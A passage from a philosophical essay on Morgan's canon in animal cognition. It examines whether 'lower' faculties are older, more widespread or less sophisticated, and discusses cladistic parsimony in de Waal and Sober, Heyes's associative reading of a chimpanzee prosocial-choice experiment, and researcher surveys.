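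Anyone who wants to rank faculties by evolution alone has to decide what to measure. One option is how long ago a faculty first appeared. Another is the rank of the species that have it, if species can be ranked. A third is the number of living species that have it.

Associative learning seems to rank low on all of these measures. It is widespread, presumably ancient, and found in many animals traditionally regarded as lowly. Its use as the usual example of a lower faculty makes it easy to overlook that the measures can disagree.

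An older bodily trait can be less widespread than a newer one. Among mammals, laying eggs is older than bearing live young, but only the platypus and the echidnas still lay eggs. Egg-laying is therefore the lower trait if "lower" means older, while live birth is lower if it means more widespread.

The three measures give different results for one form of memory. Western scrub jays hide food and return for it later. They appear to remember what they hid, where and when, since they avoid searching for a worm once enough time has passed for it to spoil. Researchers call this episodic-like memory, and some group it with planning and imagination as a form of complex cognition. Cuttlefish also appear to remember what they have eaten, where and when. The ancestors of cuttlefish and jays diverged more than 550 million years ago, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the two groups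 may have evolved this memory independently to solve similar problems in finding food.

If so, the faculty has no single age, because it arose at different times in the ancestors of jays and in those of cuttlefish. Traditional ladders place molluscs far below birds, so the same faculty would occupy two rungs. Its known spread also depends partly on how many species researchers have tested, so a ranking based on rarity would move it lower as they found it in more species.

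Even a faculty's age depends on what counts as the same faculty. The wings of bats, birds and insects all produce lift, but bat wings are made of lengthened digits and insect wings are outgrowths of the exoskeleton. Wings evolved several times if a wing is anything that keeps an animal in flight, but insects have none if a wing must be a modified forelimb. Similarly, jays and cuttlefish share a faculty if we define faculties by function, but perhaps not if we define them by mechanism. The philosopher Paul Griffiths adds that independent evolution is harder to establish than common inheritance, and researchers often know little about the constraints under which complex minds evolved. The case of the jays and cuttlefish is therefore provisional, but it shows that there may be no definite answer to whether one faculty as a whole evolved earlier than another.

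### No ladder of species

The weakest way to rank faculties is by the species that have them. Sober argues, and Steward agrees, that the hierarchy of faculties seemed more obvious to Morgan than it was because of two false assumptions. One is that evolution "always marches from simple to complex". The other, left over from the old scale of nature, is that every species is higher than, lower than or equal to every other.

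Tapeworms are a counterexample to the first assumption, since they have no gut but descend from worms that had one. Darwin's theory undermines the second because it arranges species on a branching tree. The dog and human lineages have been evolving for the same length of time since they separated, so dogs are not an earlier stage of human evolution. Some of a dog's faculties may resemble those of an ancestor shared with humans, but others may have changed since, and we can't tell which from the dog's place on the tree.

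Sober compared ants, which communicate with pheromones, with plovers, which lure predators away from the nest by pretending to have a broken wing. He thought it made no sense to ask which of these abilities was higher, because "both have their place in life's diversity". Deception may be more sophisticated than signaling with pheromones, but we would have to judge that from what the two abilities involve, not from the tree of descent.

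Morgan was less committed to a ladder than this objection might suggest, since his method of variation doesn't produce a general ranking of species. But he did write of "divergently ascending grades of organisms", which combines a ladder with a branching tree. Steward suspects that by "higher" Morgan partly meant closer to what is distinctively human.

Morgan's standard seems to have been even narrower. He measured other minds against those of educated adults in his own society, and he did not choose that standard on evolutionary grounds. He says that the only mind we know at first hand is "the civilised mind", and he discusses children and the peoples he calls uncivilised as minds that differ from it. He attributes many of these differences to education and social circumstances, which are not matters of evolutionary descent. His chief point is that such minds are hard to interpret, and he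 does not apply the canon to them.

A historical order doesn't require a ladder of species, because it can follow a single lineage. One could list faculties in the order they appeared in the ancestors of humans, and make a separate list for cuttlefish. The two lists might differ, though, and the human list would not be a standard for cuttlefish. Even a correct list would not answer Sober's objection about atrophy. In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick thinks that modern versions of the canon can do without an evolutionary scale, and that function is a better basis for ranking faculties.

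### Common and rare faculties

The number of species with a faculty can bear directly on how likely a given species is to have it, which gives spread an advantage over age and rank. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth used this point in 2012 to defend the canon. As Fitzpatrick reports her argument, it makes sense to prefer explanations by processes we already know to be widespread, because more sophisticated processes are likely to be much rarer. One widespread process is classical conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to one stimulus because it has been paired with another.

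The philosopher Peter Carruthers made a similar argument in 2008 about metacognition, the ability to reason about one's own mental states. An animal might show it by declining a test because it knows that it is unsure of the answer. Carruthers thought that first-order states could explain the experimental results, and that metacognition was probably rare because it is extremely demanding and requires existing first-order reasoning. He therefore concluded, at least provisionally, that the animals tested lacked it.

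An invented example shows when this kind of argument works. Suppose 1,000 species can learn by association, and 50 of them also have metacognition. A certain behaviour occurs in a fifth of the species with metacognition (10) and a fifth of those without it (190). If an observer knows only that a species shows this behaviour, the chance that it has metacognition is 10 in 200, or 5 per cent. Here the rarity of metacognition is a good reason to doubt that the species has it.

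Now suppose that the behaviour occurs in 40 of the 50 species with metacognition and in 40 of the 950 without it. The lower explanation is still possible, since 40 species manage the behaviour without metacognition. But the chance that a species showing it has metacognition is now 40 in 80, or one half. Metacognition is just as rare as before, but the behaviour is much more probable in species that have it. An observer who asks only whether a lower faculty *can* explain the behaviour will treat both cases alike. (Neither figure gives the chance that metacognition *produced* the behaviour, because a species might have the faculty and not use it for this purpose.)

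Carruthers's claim that metacognition requires first-order reasoning also does not by itself show that metacognition is rare. If the claim is true, metacognition cannot be more common than first-order reasoning, but it could be almost as common. Suppose 100 species have first-order reasoning and 70 of those also have metacognition. Metacognition is then the rarer faculty, yet a species picked at random from the 100 probably has it. The argument for rarity therefore depends on the claim that metacognition is too demanding to have evolved often. Fitzpatrick replies that research on metacognition is at too early a stage for anyone to know how widespread it is, and that it might be common if it brings a large enough advantage.

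He replies that Shettleworth takes for granted how much associative learning explains. The psychologist Randy Gallistel has long argued that traditional models of association cannot account even for standard conditioning experiments, and that models with much richer information processing do better. A great many species do learn in such experiments, but if Gallistel is right, this does not show that a simple associative process is widespread. The process they share might be too sophisticated to count as lower in the sense that defenders of the canon intend.

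Fitzpatrick accepts that background knowledge can favour a lower explanation. Metacognition is probably too demanding for a fruit fly's tiny brain. It is more likely in a primate closely related to humans, because humans are known to have it. He argues that since the probabilities differ between species, a rule that favours the lower faculty in every species must be wrong. This seems right as an objection to a general rule, but Shettleworth and Carruthers can still argue from rarity in particular cases if they have evidence about the species.

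Writing in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science in 2026, Marta Halina notes that people often call associative learning simple because it is so widespread, but does not think this justifies applying the canon in every case. Halina limits the canon to cases where there is good evidence for the simpler capacity. If researchers already know that a particular species can learn by association, the canon may require them to rule out that explanation before they infer something more sophisticated, such as causal learning.

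This avoids much of the trouble with spread. A researcher studying cuttlefish does not need to know how many other species learn by association, because experiments have shown that cuttlefish do. Gallistel's challenge remains, since a capacity for association may not be enough to produce the behaviour the researcher wants to explain. But the researcher can test that too, by predicting what association would lead the animal to do in a new situation and checking whether it does.

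Halina's version resembles Morgan's own exception for animals already known to have the higher process, but it also requires similar evidence about the lower one. If a species clearly has both capacities, that evidence favours neither explanation. If the evidence documented only the more sophisticated capacity, the same reasoning would favour testing that one first. Evidence about the particular species, rather than the scale, therefore determines which explanation, if either, to test first.

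Knowing how widespread a faculty is helps most when judging species that nobody has tested. If nearly every vertebrate studied so far can learn by association, an unstudied vertebrate probably can too. But this inference relies on the new species being related to the others, so how they are related and how many of the studied species have the faculty both matter.

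## Does common ancestry favour the lower explanation?

Biologists have a formal method for inferring species' traits from how the species are related. Primatologists and philosophers have applied it to minds, where it often leads to a different conclusion from Morgan's canon. When a chimpanzee and a human do the same thing, their common ancestry can be a reason to explain both behaviours by the same faculty, even if a lower faculty could explain the chimpanzee's.

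### Counting changes on a tree

The method is cladistic parsimony, a preference for the hypothesis that needs the fewest evolutionary changes on a tree of descent. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, introduces it with sparrows and robins, which have wings, and crocodiles, which do not. Suppose that their common ancestor had no wings. If sparrows and robins are each other's closest relatives, wings could have evolved just once, in an ancestor that the birds do not share with crocodiles. If robins are closer to crocodiles than to sparrows, wings must have evolved twice, or evolved once and then disappeared in crocodiles, which takes at least two changes. Parsimony therefore favours grouping the birds together.

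The count is the smallest number of changes that a hypothesis requires, and more may have happened. It also depends on which traits the ancestor is assumed to have had. If the ancestor of all three already had wings, either tree needs only one change, the loss of wings in crocodiles, so the wings don't favour either grouping.

Once biologists know the tree, they can use the same reasoning to infer what an ancestor was like. All living birds have wings, so the last common ancestor of birds probably had them too, since otherwise wings would have evolved many times. Applying the method to minds requires a further inference, from the ancestor to another living species. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, says that biologists rarely use it this way.

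Chimpanzees sometimes comfort the victim of an attack by putting an arm around him and patting his back. Humans do much the same because they feel empathy (mechanism M). The chimpanzees might feel empathy too, or they might have an alternative mechanism (A). For example, they might have learned to touch a screaming companion because the screaming then stops. Assume that either mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour, and that a distant ancestor of both species had neither.

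If chimpanzees have M, one change is enough. M evolved before the two lineages split, and both inherited it. The comforting would then be a homology, a similarity inherited from a common ancestor. If chimpanzees have A, at least two changes were needed. Perhaps M evolved in one lineage and A in the other, or one of them evolved before the split and the other later replaced it in one lineage. Parsimony therefore favours crediting chimpanzees with empathy, the higher explanation.

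### De Waal's double standard

The primatologist Frans de Waal has made this argument since 1991. In a passage from *Anthropomorphism, Anecdotes, and Animals*, reprinted in the blog post *Day 279* (2016), he distinguishes two kinds of parsimony. Cognitive parsimony, which American behaviourists took from Morgan's canon, means preferring explanations that involve lower mental capacities. Evolutionary parsimony means preferring to explain similar behaviour in close relatives by similar mental processes. De Waal points out that nobody proposes different causes for the same behaviour in dogs and wolves, and that humans and chimpanzees are genetically at least as close. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived 6–8 million years ago.

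In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, de Waal (1997) gives the example of Georgia, a chimpanzee at the Yerkes primate centre. When she saw visitors coming, she would fill her mouth with water, mingle with the other chimpanzees, wait for minutes if necessary and then spray the visitors. A behaviourist would say that the visitors' shrieks had rewarded her for spraying. De Waal objects that nobody would excuse a person on those grounds. He argues that when two closely related species act alike, "their underlying mental processes are probably the same, too".

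Georgia's behaviour is harder to use for counting changes than chimpanzees' comforting of one another. "Playing a trick on visitors" already attributes an intention to her, and whether she has one is in dispute. For Sober, two individuals can share a behaviour without making the same muscular movements, but we must be able to tell that they share it before we know the mechanism behind it. A neutral description would be that Georgia holds water in her mouth until people come close and then sprays them. De Waal had known several apes with similar habits, but these are habits of particular apes, and the method compares traits of whole species. Comforting is a better candidate because de Waal had seen many instances of apes caring for one another, and humans everywhere do it.

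### When the advantage disappears

De Waal's argument depends on a difference of one change, which is absent in several situations. The table gives the smallest number of changes in each situation, assuming that humans have M.

| Situation | If the other species has M | If the other species has A |
|---|---|---|
| A distant ancestor had neither M nor A | 1 | 2 |
| We assume nothing about the ancestor | 0 | 1 |
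| The behaviour evolved separately in the two lineages | 2 | 2 |
| A distant ancestor had A | 1 | 1 |
| The two species produce the behaviour by different neural states | 2 | 2 |

If two species show a behaviour but the species between them on the tree do not, that is evidence that the behaviour evolved separately in each. Each lineage then needed its own change to acquire a mechanism, so the total number of changes is the same whether the other species acquired M or A. Biologists speak of "slave-making" in some social insects, but Sober notes that parsimony gives no reason to look for the motives of human slavers in them. He counts this in the method's favour because it explains why an inference that looks silly is a bad one. The same applies to jays and cuttlefish if they evolved their memory for what, where and when independently.

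If a distant ancestor had A, the other species could have kept it. Only M then has to evolve, either before the split, so that both species have it, or afterwards in the human lineage alone. Sober mentions this case in a footnote, but it may be the most important row in the table for disputes about the canon, where A is usually some form of associative learning, which nearly all vertebrates seem to have. If the ancestor of humans and chimpanzees could learn by association, and that was enough to produce the behaviour, de Waal's advantage is gone. Morgan expected higher faculties to evolve from lower ones, so on his view this should be the usual case. But the count is then tied, so it does not favour the lower explanation either.

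The last row concerns what happens in the brain. Many philosophers hold that different physical states can give rise to the same mental state, so finding that two species use different neural states does not prove that their mental states differ. But it does remove the advantage of supposing that their mental states are the same. Starting from an ancestor with a third neural state, evolution needed two changes to produce the two we now find. The count is still two if one of those changes also turned M into A, because the mental change comes with the physical one.

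The brains of any two species differ in some way, and if every difference counted, there would never be a reason to extrapolate from one species to another. A difference counts only if it lies in the states that produce the behaviour. Researchers also have to choose how finely to describe those states, and humans and chimpanzees may share a state under a coarse description but not under a finer one.

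### From changes to probabilities

Evolution may not have taken the shortest route, so we need a reason to trust the hypothesis with the fewest changes. Sober argues that parsimony matters in these problems only to the extent that it reflects likelihood. Likelihood here means the probability of the observations given the hypothesis, not the probability that the hypothesis is true. An observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first.

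Using a proof by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, Sober shows that common ancestry makes relatives informative about each other under three assumptions:

1. Heritability: a descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor lacked it.
2. Chance: all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so no change is certain and none is impossible.
3. Screening-off: after two lineages split, they evolve independently. Once we know what their last common ancestor was like, the state of one lineage gives no further information about the other.

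Heritability requires only that descendants be more likely to have a trait if their ancestors had it, not that descendants usually resemble their ancestors. Suppose that 30 per cent of the lineages that start with wings still have them after some long period, while 10 per cent of those that start without wings have gained them. Wings are heritable in this sense, even though most winged lineages have lost them. Screening-off has exceptions, since one species can affect how another evolves, but Sober thinks that it often holds and that a weaker version would usually give the same qualitative result.

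From these assumptions it follows that

Pr(Self has M | Other has M) > Pr(Self has M | Other has A).

Here Self is the species whose mechanism we know, Other is the species we are asking about, and the vertical line means "given that". The fact that humans have M is therefore evidence that chimpanzees have it too.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the last common ancestor was equally likely to have M or A, and that each lineage has kept the ancestor's mechanism with a probability of 0.9. Humans and chimpanzees now have the same mechanism if both lineages kept it (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both switched (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). So if chimpanzees have M, the probability that humans have M is 0.82. If chimpanzees have A, humans have M only if exactly one lineage switched, which has a probability of 0.18. The fact that humans have M is therefore more than four times as probable if chimpanzees have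 M as it is if they have A.

If humans and chimpanzees had separate ancestors, each with an equal chance of having M or A independently of the other, the probability that humans have M would be 0.5 whether chimpanzees have M or A. Knowing about humans would then give us no evidence about chimpanzees. Sober thinks we are in this position with extraterrestrials, and arguably with computers. The evidence from very distant relatives is almost as weak. If humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor but each lineage had kept its mechanism with a probability of only 0.6, the probability that humans have M would be 0.52 if chimpanzees have M and 0.48 if they have A.

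We can also use these numbers to answer the old objection that judging other minds by our own generalises from a single case. Sober compares the problem to drawing coloured balls from one of two urns. A thousand balls reveal nothing about the other urn if the contents of the two are unrelated, but even one ball can be informative if they are related. The strength of the inference depends on how strongly our minds and others are correlated, and a sceptic who says they are not correlated at all is making a factual claim that also needs evidence.

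### How close is close enough?

De Waal adds that the argument is strongest for close relatives. Sober shows that this conclusion follows if traits change at the same rate in every lineage. If the rates differ, a species can be poor evidence about even its nearest relative, because one of the two has changed unusually fast.

Andrews and Huss note in *Assumptions in animal cognition research* that de Waal and his opponents both appeal to evolution. De Waal wrote in 1999 that the cladistic argument should make cognitive similarity "the default position" for humans and their close relatives. The psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Jesse Bering replied in 2002 that the human body and brain had undergone a "dramatic resculpting" over roughly the past four million years. If this produced new cognitive systems, they argued, researchers who insist on similarities will be unable to study what is distinctive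 about humans, or about chimpanzees.

In the example, their view means that the human lineage was less likely to have kept its ancestor's mechanism. Suppose the chance was 0.6 for humans and still 0.9 for chimpanzees. The probability that humans have M is then 0.58 if chimpanzees have M and 0.42 if they have A. The evidence still favours de Waal's side, but only slightly. A few million years is a short time, as he says, but the time alone does not show how much a particular faculty changed.

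Evidence can also favour a hypothesis without making it probable, and de Waal moves from the first to the second when he claims that the mental processes are "probably the same". In the first example, the chance that chimpanzees have M is 82 per cent, but only because M and A started out equally probable. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, accepts that de Waal is right about cladistic parsimony but calls de Waal's claim about probability "dubious". Sober agrees that a trait's presence in humans raises the probability that chimpanzees have it.

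Suppose that a distant ancestor had A, and that the probability that M had replaced it by the time of the last common ancestor is only 0.1. Each lineage has since kept its mechanism with a probability of 0.9, as before. The probability that chimpanzees have M is then 0.18 if we know nothing about humans, and rises to 0.5 once we learn that humans have M. If the probability that the last common ancestor had M were 0.05, the same evidence would raise the probability for chimpanzees from 0.14 to about 0.36, and they would still probably have A.

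This case also shows that counting changes and comparing likelihoods can give different results. When a distant ancestor had A, each hypothesis requires one change, so the count is tied. But with the probability of change at 0.1, the likelihoods are 0.5 if chimpanzees have M and about 0.11 if they have A, so humans having M still favours the hypothesis that chimpanzees have it. In *Elliott Sober Responds on Foundations of Simplicity*, a reply to a blog post, Sober says that parsimony and likelihood rank hypotheses in the same order under some models of evolution but not all. Where the two disagree about minds, the likelihoods are the better guide if we can estimate them, since they were Sober's reason for trusting the count.

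### Do chimpanzees think about minds?

The most contested question is whether chimpanzees have second-order intentionality, meaning thoughts about what others see, want or believe. Most researchers accept that they have first-order intentionality, meaning thoughts about the world. Adult humans have both. Sober assumes that a distant ancestor had neither and that second-order intentionality can evolve only in a lineage that already has first-order intentionality.

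If chimpanzees have both first-order and second-order intentionality, each could have evolved once before the human and chimpanzee lineages split, which makes two changes. If they have only first-order intentionality, it could have evolved before the split and second-order intentionality afterwards in humans, which also makes two changes. Parsimony therefore doesn't favour either view on whether chimpanzees have thoughts about minds.

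The result differs from the comforting case because we have not yet assumed anything about behaviour. When two species share a behaviour, both must have some mechanism for it, and different mechanisms require an extra evolutionary change. Here chimpanzees can lack second-order intentionality without needing anything in its place. But suppose they do something that first-order thoughts cannot explain, and that humans do it by thinking about minds. If chimpanzees also do it that way, the total is still two changes, but if they use some third mechanism, that mechanism must also have evolved, and the total rises to three.

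So the argument needs a behaviour specific to second-order intentionality. Sober says it need only be probable in animals that think about minds and improbable in animals that do not. But a behaviour that humans sometimes produce with second-order thoughts and sometimes without them would leave the count tied. A behaviour this specific may be hard to find. Povinelli and Steve Giambrone suggested that thoughts about minds may have evolved in the human lineage without at first changing much of what our ancestors did. If they are right, humans and chimpanzees could share much social behaviour that is older than any thought about minds.

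One candidate comes from experiments that Alicia Melis and colleagues published in 2006, in which a person took food away if they saw or heard a chimpanzee reach for it. The chimpanzees switched to reaching in ways the person could not detect. They may have formed beliefs about what the person could see and hear. But Sober reports that sceptics reply that the chimpanzees could have learned how to act from the person's behaviour, without thinking about the person's mind.

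In his 2015 book *Ockham's Razors*, Sober proposed testing the two accounts against each other by combining two of these experiments into one. On the mind-reading account, a single inner state, such as a belief that the person would notice, affects both of the chimpanzee's responses. If that state varies among trials with the same situation, knowing that a chimpanzee made one response should help to predict the other. On the behaviour-reading account, the situation leads to each response separately, so among those trials one response should not help to predict the other. Finding that it does help would count against the version of the lower explanation that gives each response its own rule. It would not show that the inner state was a thought about a mind, since some other state could affect both responses.

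### What the tree does to the canon

Sober concludes that parsimony conflicts with the canon in the case of chimpanzees, because an observer who followed the canon would prefer the hypothesis that chimpanzees have only first-order intentionality. The two do conflict if following the canon means accepting the lower explanation, as Morgan did with the dog that chased the rabbit. If it means only not accepting the higher explanation, parsimony and the canon agree until someone finds a behaviour specific to second-order thought.

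The conflict is harder to avoid where the behaviour is homologous and the common ancestor had neither mechanism. An observer following the canon must then withhold the higher explanation at least until the lower one fails, even though the evolutionary tree provides evidence for the higher one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of causal learning. The hypothesis with the fewest evolutionary changes may be that chimpanzees have human-like causal learning as well as associative learning, which is more cognitive processes than the canon would allow. Fitzpatrick, drawing on de Waal and a 2005 chapter by Sober, similarly argues that anyone who defends the canon as a rule of simplicity would have to explain why having fewer or less sophisticated processes should matter more than having fewer evolutionary changes.

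De Waal's argument does not justify a general preference for higher explanations either, because the calculation does not depend on which mechanism is higher. If humans turned out to comfort one another by A, the same numbers would favour A in chimpanzees by 0.82 to 0.18. This could well happen with some behaviours. Shettleworth, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that research increasingly finds "simple, unconscious and sometimes irrational processes" behind what people do. In those cases, a shared ancestor is a reason to give the lower explanation for both species.

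## Does "lower" mean less cognitively sophisticated?

Psychologists who appeal to the canon today usually rank faculties by cognitive sophistication. Reflexes and other innate responses come lowest, followed by simple conditioning and then means-end reasoning, in which an animal works out what to do from what it wants and knows. Thoughts about thoughts come highest, whether they concern the animal's own mind (metacognition) or another's. Fitzpatrick finds that this order underlies most modern statements of the canon. The psychologists Jonathon Crystal and Allison Foote, for example, wrote in 2009 that metacognition is an inappropriate explanation of experimental data if associative learning or habit could account for them.

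Many behaviourists of the early twentieth century used a two-level ranking in which "lower" meant non-cognitive and "higher" meant cognitive, and they ruled out higher explanations altogether. A 1943 textbook advised experimenters to appeal to the animal's situation, behaviour and bodily machinery, not to a mind. Fitzpatrick objects that this assumes only humans have cognitive processes, when experiments should test whether that is true.

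The modern ladder leaves that question open, but it ranks processes by different things at different levels. Conditioning differs from means-end reasoning in how an animal gets from perception to action, while metacognition differs from first-order reasoning in what the thoughts are about. Suppose a monkey feels unsure during a test and learns, through repeated reward, to skip the question whenever it feels that way. The learning is associative, which puts it near the bottom of the ladder, but the feeling belongs at the top if it is a state about what the monkey knows.

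### Defining sophistication by function

Fitzpatrick proposes defining sophistication by function rather than by an evolutionary scale. A functional definition identifies a process by what sets it off, how it affects other processes and what behaviour it produces. He compares this with how physicists define the Higgs boson by its causal role. On this approach, the scrub jays' memory for what, where and when is a kind of episodic memory regardless of how it evolved.

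However, listing functions does not rank them. To apply the canon to every pair of explanations, an observer needs a criterion that orders any two processes and a reason to prefer the less sophisticated one.

Buckner (2011), in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and ‘Mere Association’*, borrows Sober's criterion that one mechanism is higher than another if it gives an animal all the behavioural capacities the other does, and more. The criterion is clear and refers only to function, but it leaves many pairs of mechanisms unranked. A desert ant that has wandered in search of food can run straight home because it tracks how far it has gone in each direction. A scrub jay can remember which of its food stores have had time to spoil. Neither ability includes the other, so the criterion does not rank them.

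Another possible criterion, the amount of computation a process takes, would rank the rules in Fodor's example of noughts and crosses below memorising every game, though most people would call the rules more sophisticated. Mercado (2016), in *Interpretations without justification*, a commentary on a philosophical article, remarks that in these debates "more sophisticated" typically means evident in adult humans. That criterion would order many pairs of abilities, but it measures resemblance to people, and it can't order two abilities if people have both or lack both.

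A functional ranking also depends on how finely we describe the functions. Voudouris, Cheke and Halina, in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition*, discuss Johanni Brea and colleagues' two computer models of food-hiding birds. In one model, the bird replays past experiences. In the other, it links times and places with motivational states such as hunger, which lets it keep track of what it hid, where and when without replay. Both models matched what real birds did in the laboratory. If episodic-like memory is just the capacity to store and use information about what, where and when, both model birds have the same faculty. We can rank replay above the other process only if our description of the function includes what happens inside the bird.

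### Six chimpanzees and a rustling noise

Psychologists most often need such a ranking when choosing between an associative explanation and a more cognitive one. In *Simple minds*, Heyes (2012) examines this choice for a cooperation experiment by Victoria Horner, de Waal and colleagues.

They tested six female chimpanzees. In each trial, the chimpanzee took one plastic token from a bucket of mixed tokens in two colours. If she picked one colour, the experimenter gave a slice of banana each to her and a partner in the next enclosure. If she picked the other, only she got banana. Just before the test, she had learned what each colour did by picking from a bucket that held a single token. The two animals could see and hear each other through a mesh window. The slices were wrapped in noisy paper so that the chooser could hear whether her partner had received one.

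The chimpanzees picked the colour that fed both animals significantly more often than the other colour. When the next enclosure was empty, they picked at random. Horner and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees are capable of "prosocial choice" and took this as evidence against claims that chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of others.

Heyes offers a different explanation. Whenever a chimpanzee unwrapped her own slice of banana, she heard the paper rustle just before she tasted the fruit. The sound could have become rewarding in itself, as the bell did for Pavlov's dogs. Choosing one colour led to one burst of rustling and choosing the other led to two, so the chimpanzees learned to pick the colour that produced more of the sound. Their partners benefited, but this explanation doesn't require the choosers to have known or cared about that.

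The trials without a partner can't separate these explanations, because removing the partner removes both the animal that might need food and the second rustle. Wrapping the partner's banana in something silent could separate them. A chimpanzee who cares about her partner should still pick the colour that feeds both, since she can see the partner eat, while one who only likes the noise should pick at random. The predictions are reversed if the enclosure is empty and a recording of rustling paper replaces the partner's rustle. There is already some reason to doubt Heyes's explanation. The partner's rustling never brought the chooser a second slice, so a chimpanzee who could tell the two sounds apart might have lost interest in it.

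Heyes gives two reasons to think Morgan would have ranked the rustling explanation lower. It involves links between representations, whereas caring about a partner's needs would involve reasoning with rules. It also involves only concrete traces of a sound and a taste, whereas the idea of another's needs is abstract. But these two differences need not go together. The word "inflation" may bring interest rates to mind purely by habit, through a link between abstract ideas. An animal might follow a rule about concrete sensations, such as "if this tone matches the last one, press the left lever". Heyes's two measures rank these cases in opposite orders, because the link has more sophisticated content but the rule is a more sophisticated process.

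Heyes criticises researchers who never consider association, and she thinks Horner and colleagues made this mistake. But she does not conclude that the chimpanzees only liked the noise, and she also criticises researchers who accept an associative explanation whenever it fits the data. In her view, researchers should spell out the associative explanation and its rival in enough detail that they make different predictions, and then test them.

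### How much does "association" cover?

If the chimpanzees kept feeding their partners when the wrapping was silent, a defender of the associative explanation could reply that the sight of a partner eating had become rewarding too. In *Reasoning Versus Association in Animal Cognition*, Beckers, De Houwer and Dwyer (2016) warn that "associative" is often shorthand for a whole class of models of varying complexity, and that outsiders can get the impression that associative theory will explain almost any behaviour after the event. Beckers and colleagues add that the same complaint applies to cognitive explanations.

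Buckner traces the problem back to Aristotle, who denied that animals have reason and therefore had to attribute a great deal to their perception. Aristotle's lion perceives that an ox is near and rejoices that it will get a meal. In another ancient story, a dog comes to a place where the road divides into three, sniffs two of the roads and immediately takes the third. Anyone who denied the dog reason had to attribute this behaviour to some other capacity, so the "lower" part of the mind came to include more abilities. Similarly, after behaviourism stopped dominating American psychology, researchers began to group all the kinds of learning that behaviourists had studied as "mere association", although many radical behaviourists had rejected that label.

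The group is now very mixed. It includes conditioning in the spinal cords of rats after experimenters have cut the connection to the brain and, according to Heyes, part of how people judge what causes what. How efficiently people learn associations helps to predict their IQ scores, independently of working memory and processing speed.

Even ordinary conditioning may be less simple than its place on the ladder suggests. In most current models, an animal learns only when what happens differs from what it predicted. Suppose that we count a shock as 1, and that each pairing of a cue with the shock changes the strength of the cue as follows:

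change in strength = 0.5 × (outcome − prediction)

The strength of a light that comes before the shock rises from 0 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, until the light predicts the shock almost perfectly. If the experimenter then adds a noise to the light, the animal learns almost nothing about the noise because the light already predicts the shock. Psychologists call this effect blocking, and they have found it in insects, molluscs and flatworms. A person could show the same effect by reasoning that the light already accounts for the shock. Heyes accepts that people sometimes produce conditioning effects by inference, so blocking alone does not show whether a learner is using a higher or lower process.

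Gallistel's objection is more radical. He argues that even standard conditioning needs richer information processing than traditional models of association allow. An animal might, for example, time the intervals between events and compare how often shocks come when a light is on and when it is off. If animals do this, conditioning is not obviously less sophisticated than simple means-end reasoning.

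Heyes's description of the field suggests a partial reply. She points out that associative theorists have long given memory and attention important roles, and she classes association as a cognitive process and reasoning as "super-cognitive". A defender of the ranking could therefore accept that conditioning is cognitively sophisticated, as long as reasoning is more so. This might preserve the order between conditioning and metacognition, but it would make the canon less attractive to people who prefer associative explanations because such explanations seem to require so little of an animal.

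Buckner distinguishes two ways of deciding whether a process is associative or cognitive. Some researchers look at the form of the model used to describe the process, which is associative if it consists of nodes and links, and cognitive if it consists of propositions and rules. Others look for flexible behaviour that they take to be a mark of cognition. In one test, an animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then has to choose between B and D for the first time. B and D were each rewarded in one training pair and not in another, so a preference for B suggests that the animal has put the five items in order. But a model made only of links can also prefer B, for example if B gains some value from appearing beside A, which is always rewarded. The same process would then count as cognitive by the test and associative by the form of the model. Buckner thinks that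 neither approach is enough, and that researchers should keep revising each in light of the other.

Voudouris (2025), in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology*, doubts that the labels "associative" and "cognitive" mark two fundamental kinds of process. Researchers often form hypotheses about animals by analogy with either human psychology or the theory of associative learning, and Voudouris argues that this habit produces the apparent divide. Some hypotheses fit neither label well. Scrub jays that have hidden food in front of another bird often come back later and move it. They may expect the onlooker to remember the place and steal the food, or they may have learned to associate company with theft. Elske van der Vaart and colleagues built a simulation around a third possibility, that company causes stress and stress makes the birds hide food more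 often. The simulated birds behaved like real ones in the laboratory.

### What researchers mean by the canon

Scientists still use the contrast between association and cognition to describe their field. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution*, describe comparative psychologists as asking whether simple "low-level" explanations are enough or whether "cognition" is involved. But researchers may not think of the canon in those terms.

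Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues (2025), in *Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today*, surveyed researchers about the canon, the contrast between association and cognition, and parsimony in interpreting behaviour. Halina, who helped conduct the survey, reports that the more than 200 comparative psychologists in the sample do not appear to see the canon as drawing a line between associative and cognitive processes. An earlier manuscript of the survey had 319 participants. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), published in the same journal issue as the survey, concludes that researchers still value the canon but apply it more flexibly and less dogmatically than in the past.

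In an earlier survey, *The hidden side of animal cognition research* (2021), over 70 per cent of participants somewhat or strongly agreed that the canon is important for interpreting experiments. Their written comments suggest that they understood the canon in different ways. Many who commented noted that it is ambiguous or warned against applying it blindly. Most who defended it were defending a related principle instead, such as parsimony or an argument from phylogeny.

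If researchers don't use the canon to choose between association and cognition, the difficulty of defining association harms their work less than critics might suppose. But they must still be ranking explanations by some standard. One researcher might use "lower" for the explanation that requires fewer evolutionary changes, while another might use it for the one that demands less of the animal. Both could strongly agree that the canon matters and still reach opposite conclusions about the same chimpanzee.

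### A clear scale and a reason to use it

In 2014 the philosopher Irina Meketa criticised what she called the principle of cognitive simplicity. Under this principle, researchers should start by assuming that an animal uses the simplest set of cognitive processes consistent with its behaviour, and give up that assumption only for compelling evidence. Meketa argued that the principle is widespread in comparative psychology but none of the available arguments justifies it as a general rule.

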